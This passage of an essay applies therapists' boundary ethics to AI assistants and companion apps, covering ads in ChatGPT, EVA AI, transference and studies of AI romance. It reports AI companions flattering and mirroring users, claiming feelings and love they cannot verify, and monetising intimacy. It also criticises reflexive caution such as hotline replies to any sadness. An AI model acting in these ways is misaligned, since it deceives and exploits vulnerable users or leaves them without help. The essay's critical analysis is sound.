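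Ofer Zur, a psychologist who later edited a book on the subject with Lazarus, goes further in a guide for the Zur Institute, arguing that nonsexual dual relationships are more likely to prevent exploitation than cause it. In his view, therapy behind a closed door isolates the client and leaves the therapist dependent on the client's own account of events. Meeting elsewhere gives the therapist other evidence about the client's life and can make the two more equal. Zur also calls the belief that small boundary crossings lead to sex "somewhat paranoid", and holds that exploitative therapists will exploit people whether or not they have a second role.

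The last point is plausible, but it doesn't show that second roles are safe, since they may still give such therapists more opportunities. Zur's guide supports the claim about prevention with arguments but no figures. His safeguards are also fairly demanding. He says therapists should explain the risks to clients, get signed consent, consult colleagues, keep records, and ease out of any dual relationship that causes distress or a conflict of interest. In practice, he and Gottlieb may disagree mainly about where to start.

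Schank and Skovholt (1997) interviewed 16 psychologists in rural areas and small communities for *Dual-Relationship Dilemmas of Rural and Small-Community Psychologists*, and concluded that overlapping relationships are inevitable there. For example, the only psychologist in town may have a client who runs the only garage. The Canadian code quoted in Pope's collection allows that a dual relationship may be inevitable or culturally expected in rural, indigenous or immigrant communities, and that it can make the work more useful. It still requires psychologists to weigh the risks and benefits and consider whether there is a feasible alternative.

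### Is an assistant like a small town?

An assistant with many roles is a little like the rural psychologist. Denise's work, money, mother and marriage all affect one another, and an assistant with access to her deadlines can give better advice about when to visit her mother. Zur's complaint about relying on the client's account applies here too. Once Denise connects her calendar and email, the assistant has evidence about her week besides what she writes at midnight. These are good reasons to let one assistant do several jobs for the same person.

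But dual roles are tolerable in a small town partly because people there know about each other. The client who runs the garage sees how the psychologist treats waitresses and whether she pays her bills. If the psychologist cheats him, the town will hear of it, and she has to go on living there. With each extra role Denise gives her assistant, the provider learns more about her, while she learns almost nothing about the provider and can't see how it treats anyone else. So a second role, which Zur argues can make the two parties more equal, makes them less equal when an assistant takes it on.

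An AI provider has less need to combine roles than a rural psychologist does, so it has less excuse. A psychologist who refuses every client she knows may leave people with no care at all. An AI provider could keep advertising away from personal conversations, or let users run separate assistants with separate memories, and nobody would go without help. Users would lose some convenience, and the provider would probably lose some revenue.

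A closer match may be what Zur calls a mandated dual relationship, such as when a prison or military psychologist answers to both the institution and the person they are seeing. The American Psychological Association's code covers one such situation. When law, institutional policy or extraordinary circumstances require a psychologist to serve in more than one role in legal or administrative proceedings, the psychologist must explain at the outset what to expect from each role and how far confidentiality extends, and must do so again when anything changes. A soldier who knows that the psychologist also reports on fitness for duty can decide what to say. Before she starts confiding, Denise likewise needs to know who else gains from her conversations.

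### When advertisers pay

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which calls advertising "one pillar" of the business. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service. It reaches 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026), or 83 according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* (2026).

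OpenAI has taken some precautions that a therapist would recognise. It labels the ads and says that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promised not to show them to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of the company's October announcement, adds that OpenAI assesses whether each conversation is suitable for ads, to help keep them out of emotionally vulnerable contexts.

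OpenAI separates ChatGPT's ads from its answers partly through engineering. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the company's custom model infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation.

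If this works as described, it largely addresses the concern about objectivity in standard 3.05. The concern about exploitation remains, because a system built to sell things still reads the conversation. The same concern would arise if a colleague listened to a therapist's sessions to choose which products to advertise to clients, even if the therapist's advice were honest.

Long memory makes this harder to contain. OpenAI explains on its help pages that when ad personalisation is on, ChatGPT may use selected signals from a user's other chats and memory to choose ads. Users can turn this off, and personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) described a more cautious arrangement in August, in which ChatGPT did not use memory to choose ads until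 the user opted in. How ChatGPT chooses a user's ads may therefore depend on where they live and on their settings.

Suppose Denise had asked for a restaurant for her anniversary on a plan with ads and personalisation. A check on that conversation alone would find only an ordinary commercial request. The sensitive material is in the July chats. It could affect the ads, depending on which signals the provider selects, and Denise cannot easily check this. The provider of an assistant with long memory therefore has to keep ads out of sensitive conversations and also avoid using what users say there to choose ads elsewhere.

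Sorting conversations is difficult. OpenAI listed WeightWatchers among the successes in its October announcement. A measurement firm found that winning a customer through ChatGPT cost 15.3% less than the company's benchmark for paid search. Some people who ask about losing weight want a meal plan, but others are ashamed of their bodies or have an eating disorder, so an ad that is unremarkable for one user would be cruel to another.

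In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. This is some evidence that people don't find them intrusive, but poor evidence that the ads are harmless, because clients often keep trusting a therapist who is exploiting them, and their trust makes the exploitation possible.

ChatGPT shows ads only on its free plan and the inexpensive Go plan. Free users can refuse the ads, but they then get fewer messages. This amounts to bartering attention for service. Psychologists may accept goods or services instead of money only if the arrangement is not exploitative and there is no clinical reason against it. The version of the family therapists' code that Pope quotes also required a request from the client and a clear written contract. Few ChatGPT users asked for this exchange. Still, many could not afford a subscription,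 and a free assistant with ads may be better for them than none. But people with less money are then more likely to get an adviser with a conflict of interest.

Tests of chatbots usually miss this kind of conflict. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* (Sobowale and Humphrey, 2025) scored four popular therapy chatbots from OpenAI's store, partly on whether they distinguished their role from a friend's or romantic partner's and whether they avoided undisclosed advertising. The researchers played depressed clients and asked questions such as "Are you my friend?" The chatbots scored between 0.75 and 1 out of 1 on the section about rapport and boundaries. But a labelled ad would pass such a test whatever information was used to choose it, because the researchers see only the conversation.

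### Selling closeness

Companion apps have a more direct conflict because they sell closeness. Fortune (2025) reported that many AI apps aim for engagement and blur companionship with therapy in ways that therapists' ethics would not allow. Some mental health workers said much the same after trying two of these apps. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) asked eight people, including trainee psychotherapists, social workers and crisis line volunteers, to talk to Replika and to Wysa, a mental health chatbot, as one of their clients might.

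A trainee psychotherapist said the chatbot went from being empathetic to "suddenly asking for more money", and felt treated as a source of revenue. Another, who was awarded points and levels by Replika while she described something horrible, thought it was keeping her engaged for its own purposes. A crisis line volunteer wondered whether Wysa's poor replies were meant to push users into paying for the human therapist it also offered. There is no evidence that they were. But a client who suspects this will discount good advice along with bad, so a conflict of interest can do damage even when nobody acts on it.

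The study is small, and its participants, who averaged less than two years' experience, were role-playing. The interviews date from mid-2023, so the participants' complaints about the quality of the replies are out of date. Their complaints about payment are less dated, because better models do not remove the reason for asking users to pay. Moylan and Doherty also note that users were divided about monetisation in earlier research, which suggests that professionals may mind it more than the people who pay.

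EVA AI, a companion app with romantic characters, shows how many roles one product can combine. On the App Store, the company promises a character who "remembers the little things" and says that not everything opens up right away. Users buy a currency called neurons to unlock more intimate content. In 2026 the company told TechRadar that it was hiring an "AI Companionship Therapist", who could charge $200 a session. According to TechRadar's *When AI dating goes wrong* (2026), EVA AI surveyed 1,000 adults with AI partners. Of these, 68% said an argument with their AI affected the rest of their day, and 72% wished that therapists specialised in such relationships.

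Markus Brinsa examined EVA AI's recruitment page at the end of August for the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly. The page invited therapists to apply and prospective clients to join a waiting list on the same screen. Therapists needed no experience with AI. The company had not announced an appointment. Reading one romantic message in the app cost two neurons. Brinsa found nothing on the page about who would pay for the sessions, who would keep the clinical records, or whether the therapist could refer a client to independent care. He also found no published method for the survey.

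The company would then earn money from an attachment and also arrange treatment for the distress it causes. That alone does not make the therapist's position improper, since many good therapists work for clinics, universities and employers with interests of their own. People hurt by these relationships may well need someone who won't laugh at them. TechRadar also interviewed EVA AI's existing relationship expert, the psychotherapist Jaime Bronstein, who called users' jealousy over their AI characters "a very positive thing" because it gave them something to work through. Bronstein also warned that treating such relationships as a game can be dangerous. Both opinions may be clinically sound, but a client cannot know whether a therapist with no tie to the company would have said the same about jealousy.

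Any psychologist who applied would have to consider standard 3.06. The job might be acceptable if EVA AI had no access to the clinical records and no say in the treatment, and if the therapist's income did not depend on whether clients kept using the app. The therapist would also have to be free to tell a client to delete the app.

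## Does transference occur with an assistant, and how should it respond?

In July, Denise told her assistant that it listened the way her father used to. A psychoanalyst would suspect transference, since she seems to be carrying over feelings from an earlier relationship. Therapists have argued for more than a century about how to respond to such feelings, and the classic discussion is about patients who fall in love with their therapists.

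### Freud on patients in love

Freud (1915), in *Observations on Transference-Love*, describes a woman who declares her love for the analyst treating her. If she moves to a second analyst, she falls in love with that one too, and then with a third. Freud concludes that the analytic situation produces the love, so the analyst has no reason to feel flattered. He also finds the timing suspicious, because the patient suddenly announces that she is well and will talk only about her love, typically just when she was about to remember something painful. In his view, she had been fond of the analyst for some time, and that fondness has now become a form of resistance that halts the treatment.

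Freud argues that an analyst who returns a patient's love lets her repeat in life what she was supposed to remember and understand, and loses his influence over her illness. But Freud compares telling her to suppress the feeling to calling up a spirit from the underworld and sending it back without asking it a question. She would feel humiliated, and neither of them would learn anything. Freud also rejects the compromise of professing affection while keeping things chaste, because the treatment depends on truthfulness and an analyst caught pretending loses his authority. Freud thinks the analyst should let her longing persist without satisfying it, and help her trace it to its origins in childhood.

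Analysts used to tell patients who fell in love with them that the love wasn't genuine because it only copied earlier loves. Freud admits that this argument is weak, since all love copies earlier loves. The analyst must gain no personal advantage from the patient's love because he brought it about by starting the treatment. "The patient's willingness makes no difference," Freud writes, because the whole responsibility is the analyst's.

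Freud's evidence was clinical experience, and he considered only women in love with male analysts. Later clinicians kept most of his advice but changed some of the theory. In an introduction to a 1993 reprint, Gabbard suggests calling the feelings displaced rather than unreal, and says that modern analysts see any transference as a mixture of a real relationship and remnants of an old one. Richard, a 79-year-old outpatient quoted in *Older patients' perspectives on the therapeutic relationship with young psychotherapists*, gave his therapist flowers and said, "we have been together for a while now." Some of his feeling may come from earlier loves, but he was also lonely and missed having someone to talk to. Gabbard adds that therapists can explore a wish for the therapist's love with patients who know it is not a reasonable goal, but patients who pursue the therapist in earnest see nothing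 to explore.

Discussing these feelings may matter less than analysts have assumed. A Norwegian trial, *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)*, randomly assigned 69 depressed adolescents to psychoanalytic therapy with or without discussion of the patient's relationship with the therapist. Both groups improved substantially. They did not differ significantly on the main measure, though the group that discussed the relationship did better on measures of depression. So people can benefit from help without examining what they feel about the helper. This suits assistants, which should not analyze a user's feelings about them unless the user asks.

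### The secretary who wanted privacy

People had strong reactions to computer programs long before language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a therapist by turning what people typed into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months. *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) recounts that she typed a few sentences to it one day and then asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, other users still felt close to the program after Weizenbaum explained that it understood nothing.

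Weizenbaum also published a conversation in which a young woman tells the program, "You are like my father in some ways." The conversation is poor evidence of transference, although that line looks like a textbook case. Berry and Ciston found that the woman hopes to get along with her father in a 1965 draft, but with her mother in the published text. They suspect she may be a composite of several users. The secretary did exist, but nobody knows what she typed. Her request shows that someone who knows what a program is may still want to confide in it, so a notice saying "you are talking to an AI" will probably not prevent strong feelings.

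### Transference, attachment and anthropomorphism

Three things can lie behind a remark like Denise's. Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts or feelings to a machine, as she would if she believed the assistant was sorry to hear about Irene. Attachment is a lasting bond, which classic attachment theory defines by four functions: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

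*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (2025) describes a modern version of transference theory, in which people apply patterns from past relationships to new ones, often without noticing. Someone can do this with an assistant without being attached to it. For example, a man with a scornful father might read contempt into an assistant's correction of his spreadsheet, then close the program without regret.

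The evidence for attachment is thinner than the popular use of the word suggests. Dolan reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, which examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots, two of them preprints. People in these studies formed bonds that mattered to them, but the studies did not establish attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review is not exhaustive, covers nothing after 2025, and relies on a search that was partly reconstructed because the original records were lost. It leaves attachment unproven but does not rule it out.

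Other researchers are more willing to speak of attachment. Harvard D3 describes AI companions as "Hyper Attachment Objects", which combine personal, empathetic replies with constant availability and little risk of rejection. It cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* describes another study, in which about 39% of participants saw AI as a constant, dependable presence. But feeling close to something, or finding it dependable, meets at most part of the definition.

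Better studies would test all four functions in the same people over several months. Researchers could ask users to give up their assistant for a week and see whether they missed that particular one or were content with a rival product. They could also check whether people who confide in an assistant become bolder elsewhere, as people with a secure base should, or stay at home more. To show addiction, researchers would instead need evidence that people lose control of their use, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite real harm.

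To demonstrate transference, a study would have to show that expectations carry over from a particular earlier relationship. Researchers might have users describe their parents, then ask them weeks later how they expect an assistant to react to a mistake. If each user's expectations matched their own parents better than other users' parents, that would be a good sign of transference. The closest evidence so far is correlational. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026), a survey of 277 active users of AI companions, reports that attachment style and age shape users' intimacy with the companions. People seem to relate to AI companions in their usual ways, but this doesn't show that Denise's feelings about her father have transferred to her assistant.

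### What people in love with an AI report

Most of what researchers know about these bonds comes from people who call them love. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025), in *'My Dataset of Love'*, analysed 1,766 posts and 60,925 comments about AI romance on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and interviewed 23 people, 12 of whom were in such relationships. Users told their AI partners a great deal without fear of stigma, and felt better for it. One woman called her AI partner "my soulmate compared to my husband", and said she could still feel his essence when a change of model altered how he spoke. But some users grieve after such changes, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

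Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conducted 62 hours of interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with an AI. *The AI Amplifier Effect* concludes that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings, which would explain why some people find relief and others get worse. This is a plausible reading of the interviews, but because they took place at one point in time, it is hard to separate what the AI amplified from what would have happened anyway.

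*The fragility of AI companionship* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) reports on 25 people with close, mostly romantic relationships with chatbots. Seventeen of them used ChatGPT, so these relationships are not limited to products built for romance. Participants were unsure whether the AI could feel anything, whether the company would change it, and whether such a relationship was legitimate. Because all three studies drew on Xiaohongshu, whose users are mostly women, their findings support one another less than those of studies with separate populations would. Zhang and Xie's participants also had an average age of 26, and the findings may not apply to men, older people or Americans.

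An American case is closer to hers. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes Vera, a 44-year-old from Massachusetts who first used AI for tasks such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she and a customised version of Claude were exchanging declarations of love. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait, "it just kind of happened."

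Users describe real benefits. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* (2026) notes that Replika users experience its love as unconditional, and that people who have suffered emotional neglect can find such reliability restorative. It also cites a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. These accounts come from people who chose to keep using the product, so we can learn little from them about the average user, but they are still evidence. Clinicians would be foolish to tell someone who feels less alone that the comfort doesn't count because it came from an app.

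The psychotherapist Esther Perel takes relationships with AI seriously. The Australian Psychological Society's *The rise of AI-human intimacy in therapy* discusses a couples session she held for her podcast with a young man and his AI girlfriend, Astrid. When asked whether she would advise clients against such relationships, Perel said she would first ask about their friends, family and work, and whether anyone's life would be different without them. The psychological researcher Raquel Peel thought the man could be practising skills he needed with people. Perel was less sure, because a company had built Astrid to keep him involved.

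### What takes the place of countertransference?

Freud told analysts to keep their own feelings about patients in check. Many therapists now also use those feelings to understand the patient. In an example from *Beyond the black box* (2025), a patient who cannot admit to being angry behaves in ways that irritate the therapist, whose irritation is a clue to the patient's anger. *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis* (2025) doubts that an AI could understand patients this way, because it cannot feel.

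An assistant does have tendencies from its training, though. A model trained partly on users' approval may learn to please them, much like a therapist who needs to be loved. The therapist who gave away the leather tissue case came to understand that gift through supervision, which Denise's assistant doesn't have.

The best evidence of this pull comes from companion apps. *Illusions of Intimacy*, an analysis of conversations between users and AI companions, found that the companions mirrored users' emotions turn by turn. They also expressed too much love and optimism and too little anger or disgust, and went along with 60 to 70% of sexual and violent messages. The study was observational, so it doesn't show that training for approval was the cause. Companion apps are also meant to be affectionate, so a general-purpose assistant may behave better.

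Long memory can also make transference harder to notice. A therapist may remind a patient of her father in one respect but will differ from him in many others, and those differences help her notice what she has been assuming. An assistant can lose such differences one at a time. When Denise objected to its suggestion of a counsellor, the software saved her objection as a preference, and the assistant now resembles the father who simply listened a little more than before. Peel says that talking to an AI you have influenced is "a dialogue with yourself", which may be useful for reflection but is a poor way to discover that you are mistaken.

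Only the provider could do a supervisor's job. It could ask the assistant the same question about a marriage with and without a user's stored memories, and have clinicians compare the answers. If the advice became more agreeable as the memory grew, the provider would have found something like a therapist's blind spot and could correct it.

### When an assistant talks about its feelings

Therapists who disclose something about themselves usually know whether it is true, so their main question is whether it will help the client. An assistant's statements about itself are often false or impossible to verify. "I missed you" is false even if machines can have feelings, because the model does nothing between messages that could amount to missing anyone. "I felt the same when my mother was ill" is made up. "I care about you" is harder to judge, but nobody can currently verify it, and Zhang and Xie's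 interviewees were already struggling with that uncertainty. An assistant that professes love tells them the feeling is real, which is the answer most likely to keep them using it.

An assistant's promise can be worse than a claim about its feelings. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees feared that the platform's rules would take her AI partner away. The partner had told her, "As you exist, so do I commit myself," but only the company could have kept that commitment.

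Freud's objection to feigned affection therefore applies to assistants with some force, but his reason for frustrating the patient does not. He wanted her longing to persist because it would drive the treatment. Denise is not in treatment, so there is no point in making an assistant cold. His warning about humiliation also applies, because an assistant that responds to every kind word with a paragraph about being a language model treats affection as a mistake.

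When Denise says the assistant listens the way her father did, it could say that those calls must have meant a lot to her and ask what he was like. It should not explain her feelings to her or offer to take his place. If she sincerely asks whether it cares, it should tell her briefly that it is an AI and can't claim to care as he did. The assistant can play a character in love when someone has asked for a love scene, because that person knows the lines are fiction. But if they ask a sincere question during the scene, it should still answer honestly.

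### Romance and sex

Standard 10.05 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids psychologists to have sex with current therapy clients, without exception. Standard 10.08 extends the ban for at least two years after therapy ends, and beyond that in all but the most unusual circumstances. Even then, the psychologist must show that there has been no exploitation, given factors such as how intense the therapy was, how it ended, and whether, during therapy, the psychologist hinted at a later romance.

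One reason for the ban is that clients find it hard to refuse a therapist. *Professional Boundaries and Ethical Obligations in Saudi Arabia* warns that clients' dependence can outlast the therapy, and that therapists may use the end of therapy as an excuse by saying they waited.

The other reason for the ban is harm to patients. In a national survey that Ken Pope and Valerie Vetter published in 1991, American psychologists described 958 patients who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist. The respondents thought about 90% of these patients had been harmed, and about 14% had attempted suicide. These figures probably overstate the rate of harm, since unharmed patients had less reason to see another therapist and some of the suicide attempts may have had other causes. But a far lower rate would still justify a complete ban, because clients can look for love elsewhere.

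Much of this does not apply to an adult who opens a companion app looking for a partner. They have no treatment to ruin and have asked for romance from the start. There is also no evidence yet of harm comparable to what Pope and Vetter found. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (2026) describes research on AI romance as observational and at an early stage, with users reporting both good and bad outcomes. A ban modelled on standard 10.05 would deprive many adults of something they value on the basis of an analogy.

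Freud's point about responsibility still applies. He thought it senseless for analysts to urge patients to fall in love, and a provider that designs a character to win a user's love does the same. Even if the user is willing, that provider is still responsible for how it profits, for instance by charging for intimate messages when the user is most upset.

The argument from choice also fails for children. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), Meta's internal rules once explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and the Grok app offered a sexually explicit companion while its iOS version was reportedly rated for ages 12 and over. A rule without exceptions is as appropriate here as in therapy.

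Vera and Denise fall between the client and the companion app's customer, because each came to an assistant for something else. Someone who has spent months confiding in an assistant about her marriage is more like a client, and the assistant should not be the one to introduce romance or hint that a more expensive plan would allow it. Standard 10.08 similarly counts a therapist's hints against them. If she raises the idea, a provider that permits romance could ask her to set it up separately, with a new memory that contains nothing from those conversations. A waiting period would achieve much less, because an assistant's file could still contain every entry after two years, when a therapist would have forgotten some of what a client said.

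## Which behaviours of an assistant would count as boundary violations?

It is fairly simple to forbid an assistant to start a romance with someone who came for other help. Most other conduct is harder to judge, because clinicians can condemn very few acts without knowing the context. In *Preventing Boundary Violations in Clinical Practice*, Gutheil and Brodsky (2008) name sex with a patient and trading shares on a patient's revelations as acts that are wrong in any context. Their example of an act that depends on context is a patient doing a clinician's laundry. This would be exploitation in ordinary talking therapy, but it may be part of the agreed arrangement in a residential programme where staff and residents share the chores. A therapist might also supply a dirty sweatshirt so that a patient who is terrified of public places can practise going to a laundromat.

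Their test is "Cui bono?", or who benefits. Conduct that demonstrably serves the patient is presumably within bounds, although good intentions excuse little if the therapist could have foreseen harm. With an assistant, the provider may be the one who benefits. If Denise asked her assistant to remind her at nine in the evening about Irene's tablets, the reminder serves her. But a message at that hour saying "I've been thinking about you" serves the provider if it sends such messages to people who have been using the product less.

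An assistant violates a boundary if it departs from the help the user came for and either exploits the user or does harm that the provider could have foreseen. The user cannot commit a violation. Gutheil and Brodsky point out that patients have no professional code to break, so they may flirt, shout or make demands, and the therapist remains responsible for what happens next.

### The nine areas

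In their 1993 article, Gutheil and Gabbard went through nine areas in which boundary questions arise. Most have a counterpart in an assistant.

| Area | Example in therapy | Counterpart in an assistant | Probable violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Employing a patient | Being a tool, confidant and seller at once | Selling to someone who is confiding |
| Time | Very long sessions late in the day | Length of conversations; unprompted messages | Prolonging a chat the user is trying to end |
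| Place | Meeting in a restaurant | The device and company in which a subject comes up | Raising a private matter on a shared screen |
| Money | Business deals with a patient | Subscriptions, ads and purchases | Charging for comfort when the user is most upset |
| Gifts and services | Accepting a dining table | Free credits; favours asked of the user | Offering credits in return for intimate details |
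| Clothing | Seductive dress | None in text; otherwise an avatar's appearance | A sexualised avatar the user didn't choose |
| Language | First names, endearments | Tone, pet names, flattery | Seductive wording the user didn't ask for |
| Self-disclosure | Telling a patient about a divorce | Statements about its own feelings or past | Complaining of loneliness |
| Physical contact | A hug | None, except touch described in words | Describing a caress outside any agreed fiction |

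Limits on time partly protect the therapist, who needs sleep and has other patients. An assistant doesn't need that protection, so answering Denise at midnight is not a violation, and it may help her on a bad night. Place may matter more for an assistant than for a therapist, because a therapist usually sees a patient alone in one room, while Denise uses the same assistant at work, in bed and with Paul sitting next to her.

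Self-disclosure can be a boundary violation for an assistant, as it can for a therapist. Gutheil and Gabbard (1998), in *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, observe that therapists cannot avoid revealing something about themselves, even through their furniture. Disclosure becomes a problem when it burdens the patient and reverses the roles. In one of their cases, a patient asked his therapist where she was going the following week, and she blurted out that she was visiting her very ill mother. He left looking worried. When she raised it after her return, he said that his own mother had always confided her problems to him, and discussing the slip made it useful. An assistant that complains of loneliness also reverses the roles. It could apologise to that user the next day, but only the provider can stop it from saying the same thing to other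 users.

### Do small crossings lead to serious violations?

Many clinicians watch small departures closely because they fear these will lead, step by step, to sex with patients. Gabbard found that boundaries had eroded gradually beforehand in the vast majority of the sexual misconduct cases he studied. Financial exploitation can also develop gradually. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* (Norris, Gutheil and Strasburger, 2003) describes a woman who ended up bankrupt. Her psychiatrist treated her for ten years, and in that time he sold her two boats she had never seen, paid her $200 for a silver service appraised at $1,600, and accepted a refrigerator and a dining table as gifts.

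Kroll (2001), in *Boundary Violations*, objects that this argument reasons backwards from therapists who abused patients. They may well have started with small departures, but we also need to know how many therapists make the same departures and never abuse anyone. In one survey he cites, almost 70% of psychologists used self-disclosure at least sometimes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 therapists in 1,000 have sex with a patient, and that all 10 had talked to patients about themselves. If 700 of the 1,000 do so, about 1.4% of those who disclose go on to abuse, compared with 1% of all therapists. Self-disclosure would then be a risk factor but a very poor warning sign. Norris and her colleagues accept part of this, saying that self-disclosure is often the last step before sexual relations but does not inevitably lead to them.

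Licensing boards have sometimes assumed that minor boundary crossings inevitably lead to serious violations. In one hearing that Gutheil and Gabbard quote, a patient had asked a psychiatrist to suggest some churches, and the psychiatrist had given the patient a list that included the psychiatrist's own. An expert witness testified that the two "could be sitting next to each other in the church", and that this might lead to further trouble. Nobody showed how the psychiatrist had exploited the patient.

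Kroll also retells a case in which a snowstorm stranded a young woman at her therapist's home office, and his children invited her to dinner. The therapist feared that this would ruin the treatment, but she noticed how ordinary the house and the chicken dinner were, and gradually stopped pressing him for personal information. Kroll says that both sides can find such anecdotes.

Believing in the slippery slope can even lead a therapist to commit more violations. Psychiatric Times' *Boundary Concerns in Clinical Practice* describes therapists who commit one violation and then conclude that they have to continue, because the patient might report them if they stop. But a therapist can always admit the mistake, apologise and return to professional conduct.

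An assistant might slide for a different reason, because the text it works from can include its own earlier replies and notes in memory. If it called Denise "dear" on Tuesday, it may be more likely to do so on Wednesday. This mechanism is plausible but not established. Providers are well placed to test it because they have the base rates that Kroll found missing. They could compare users whom the assistant addressed with endearments in the first month with similar users whom it didn't, and see whether more of the first group were in a romance with it by the sixth month.

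### When boundary rules do harm

By 1998 Gutheil and Gabbard thought the reaction against boundary violations had gone too far. In one case, a patient sobbed in her internist's office over several deaths in her family. He phoned her that evening to check that she was all right, and she reported him to the licensing board for calling her at home. Gutheil and Gabbard worried that frightened clinicians would become rigid and that patients would suffer as a result. They wanted boards to examine each case in context instead of using checklists.

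In another of their cases, a community case manager took a paranoid young woman to appointments and brought the woman's family on a beach trip with her own family. The patient became strongly attached and was furious when the case manager became pregnant and had to stop. The patient's parents filed a complaint. There was no evidence of exploitation or harm, but the board judged the case manager by the standards of a psychoanalyst.

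Kroll goes further and doubts that many so-called crossings are near a boundary at all. Handing a crying patient a tissue counts as a crossing only on a very narrow idea of therapy, but once it has that label, a therapist may have to defend it in court. The psychiatrist Robert Simon had published 11 guidelines, and Kroll sees many of them as a mixture of psychoanalytic tradition and recent legal and political pressure. He examines three closely: neutrality, relative anonymity and a stable fee policy. He cites a trainee analyst who stayed so neutral that he did not ask about a patient's seriously ill baby. The patient quit at the next session, telling him that he was sicker than she was. Kroll would keep the broad principles, such as not exploiting patients and remembering the difference in power, and he does not question the ban on sex with patients.

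These criticisms apply more strongly to assistants. Denise's assistant drafts emails about the cost of care and keeps track of appointments, so it has more in common with the case manager than with an analyst. A provider that feared lawsuits could easily repeat the board's mistake, for example by having the assistant answer every mention of sadness with a hotline number and a reminder that it is not a therapist. Rules against exploitation can be applied to assistants much more safely than rules about tone.

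### Two clinical tools

Epstein and Simon's Exploitation Index (1990) is a questionnaire meant to give therapists an early warning. It has 32 questions about their conduct, thoughts and feelings toward patients over the past two years. The therapist scores each answer from 0 ("never") to 3 ("often") and adds up the scores. The questions cover such things as asking patients for favours, using what they reveal for financial gain, and finding it painful when a patient wants to come less often. A high score is a reason to seek advice and does not prove abuse. One weakness is that the index depends on honest answers, and Norris and her colleagues think denial helps the problem persist.

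Ken Pope and Patricia Keith-Spiegel's *A practical approach to boundaries in psychotherapy* (2008) helps therapists decide about a particular crossing. In outline, its nine steps are:

1. Imagine the best and worst outcomes of crossing the boundary, and of not crossing it.
2. Consult the research on this kind of crossing.
3. Check the ethics codes, professional guidelines and law.
4. Find at least one colleague who will give honest feedback.
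5. Pay attention to any unease, and work out what is causing it.
6. Explain to clients at the start what kind of therapy you offer and how you work.
7. Refer clients whom you cannot treat competently.
8. Obtain informed consent for any planned crossing.
9. Write down why the crossing should help the client.

The procedure does not always favour caution, because its first step considers the downsides of holding back. Gutheil and Brodsky offer a shorter check. Something may be wrong if a therapist feels unable to record an interaction, discuss it with the patient or show it to a colleague.

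All these tools assume a person who can examine their own motives. For an assistant, staff at the provider or an outside auditor would need to look for evidence instead. Some of the questions adapt easily:

| Question for a therapist | Question for an audit | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do you ask patients for favours? | Does the assistant ask for things that mainly help the provider, such as reviews? | A search of its replies |
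| Do you profit from what patients reveal? | Do users see different offers after confiding a problem? | Matched test accounts |
| Is it painful when a patient wants to come less often? | How does the assistant reply to someone who plans to use it less? | Scripted conversations |
| Do you make exceptions for special patients? | Are the limits looser for heavy users or big spenders? | The same requests from new and old accounts |
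| What could happen if you don't cross the boundary? | What happens to users after the assistant declines a personal subject? | Follow-up surveys |
| Could you show this to a colleague? | Would the provider publish the instructions behind this behaviour? | The instructions |

### What tests have found

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a clinical review. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors instructed language models to act as cognitive behavioural therapists and discussed their own problems with them in 110 sessions. The counsellors met weekly to discuss what went wrong. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. Iftikhar and colleagues identified 15 violations and grouped them under five themes: ignoring the client's context, poor collaboration, deceptive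 empathy, unfair discrimination, and poor handling of safety and crises.

The three psychologists objected to both excessive agreement and coldness from the model. In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The model dwelt on how heavy that burden must be, and all three psychologists thought it had reinforced the belief. In another, a client said that the day was lonely and too depressing, and the model replied that it was unable to help, which one psychologist called abandonment.

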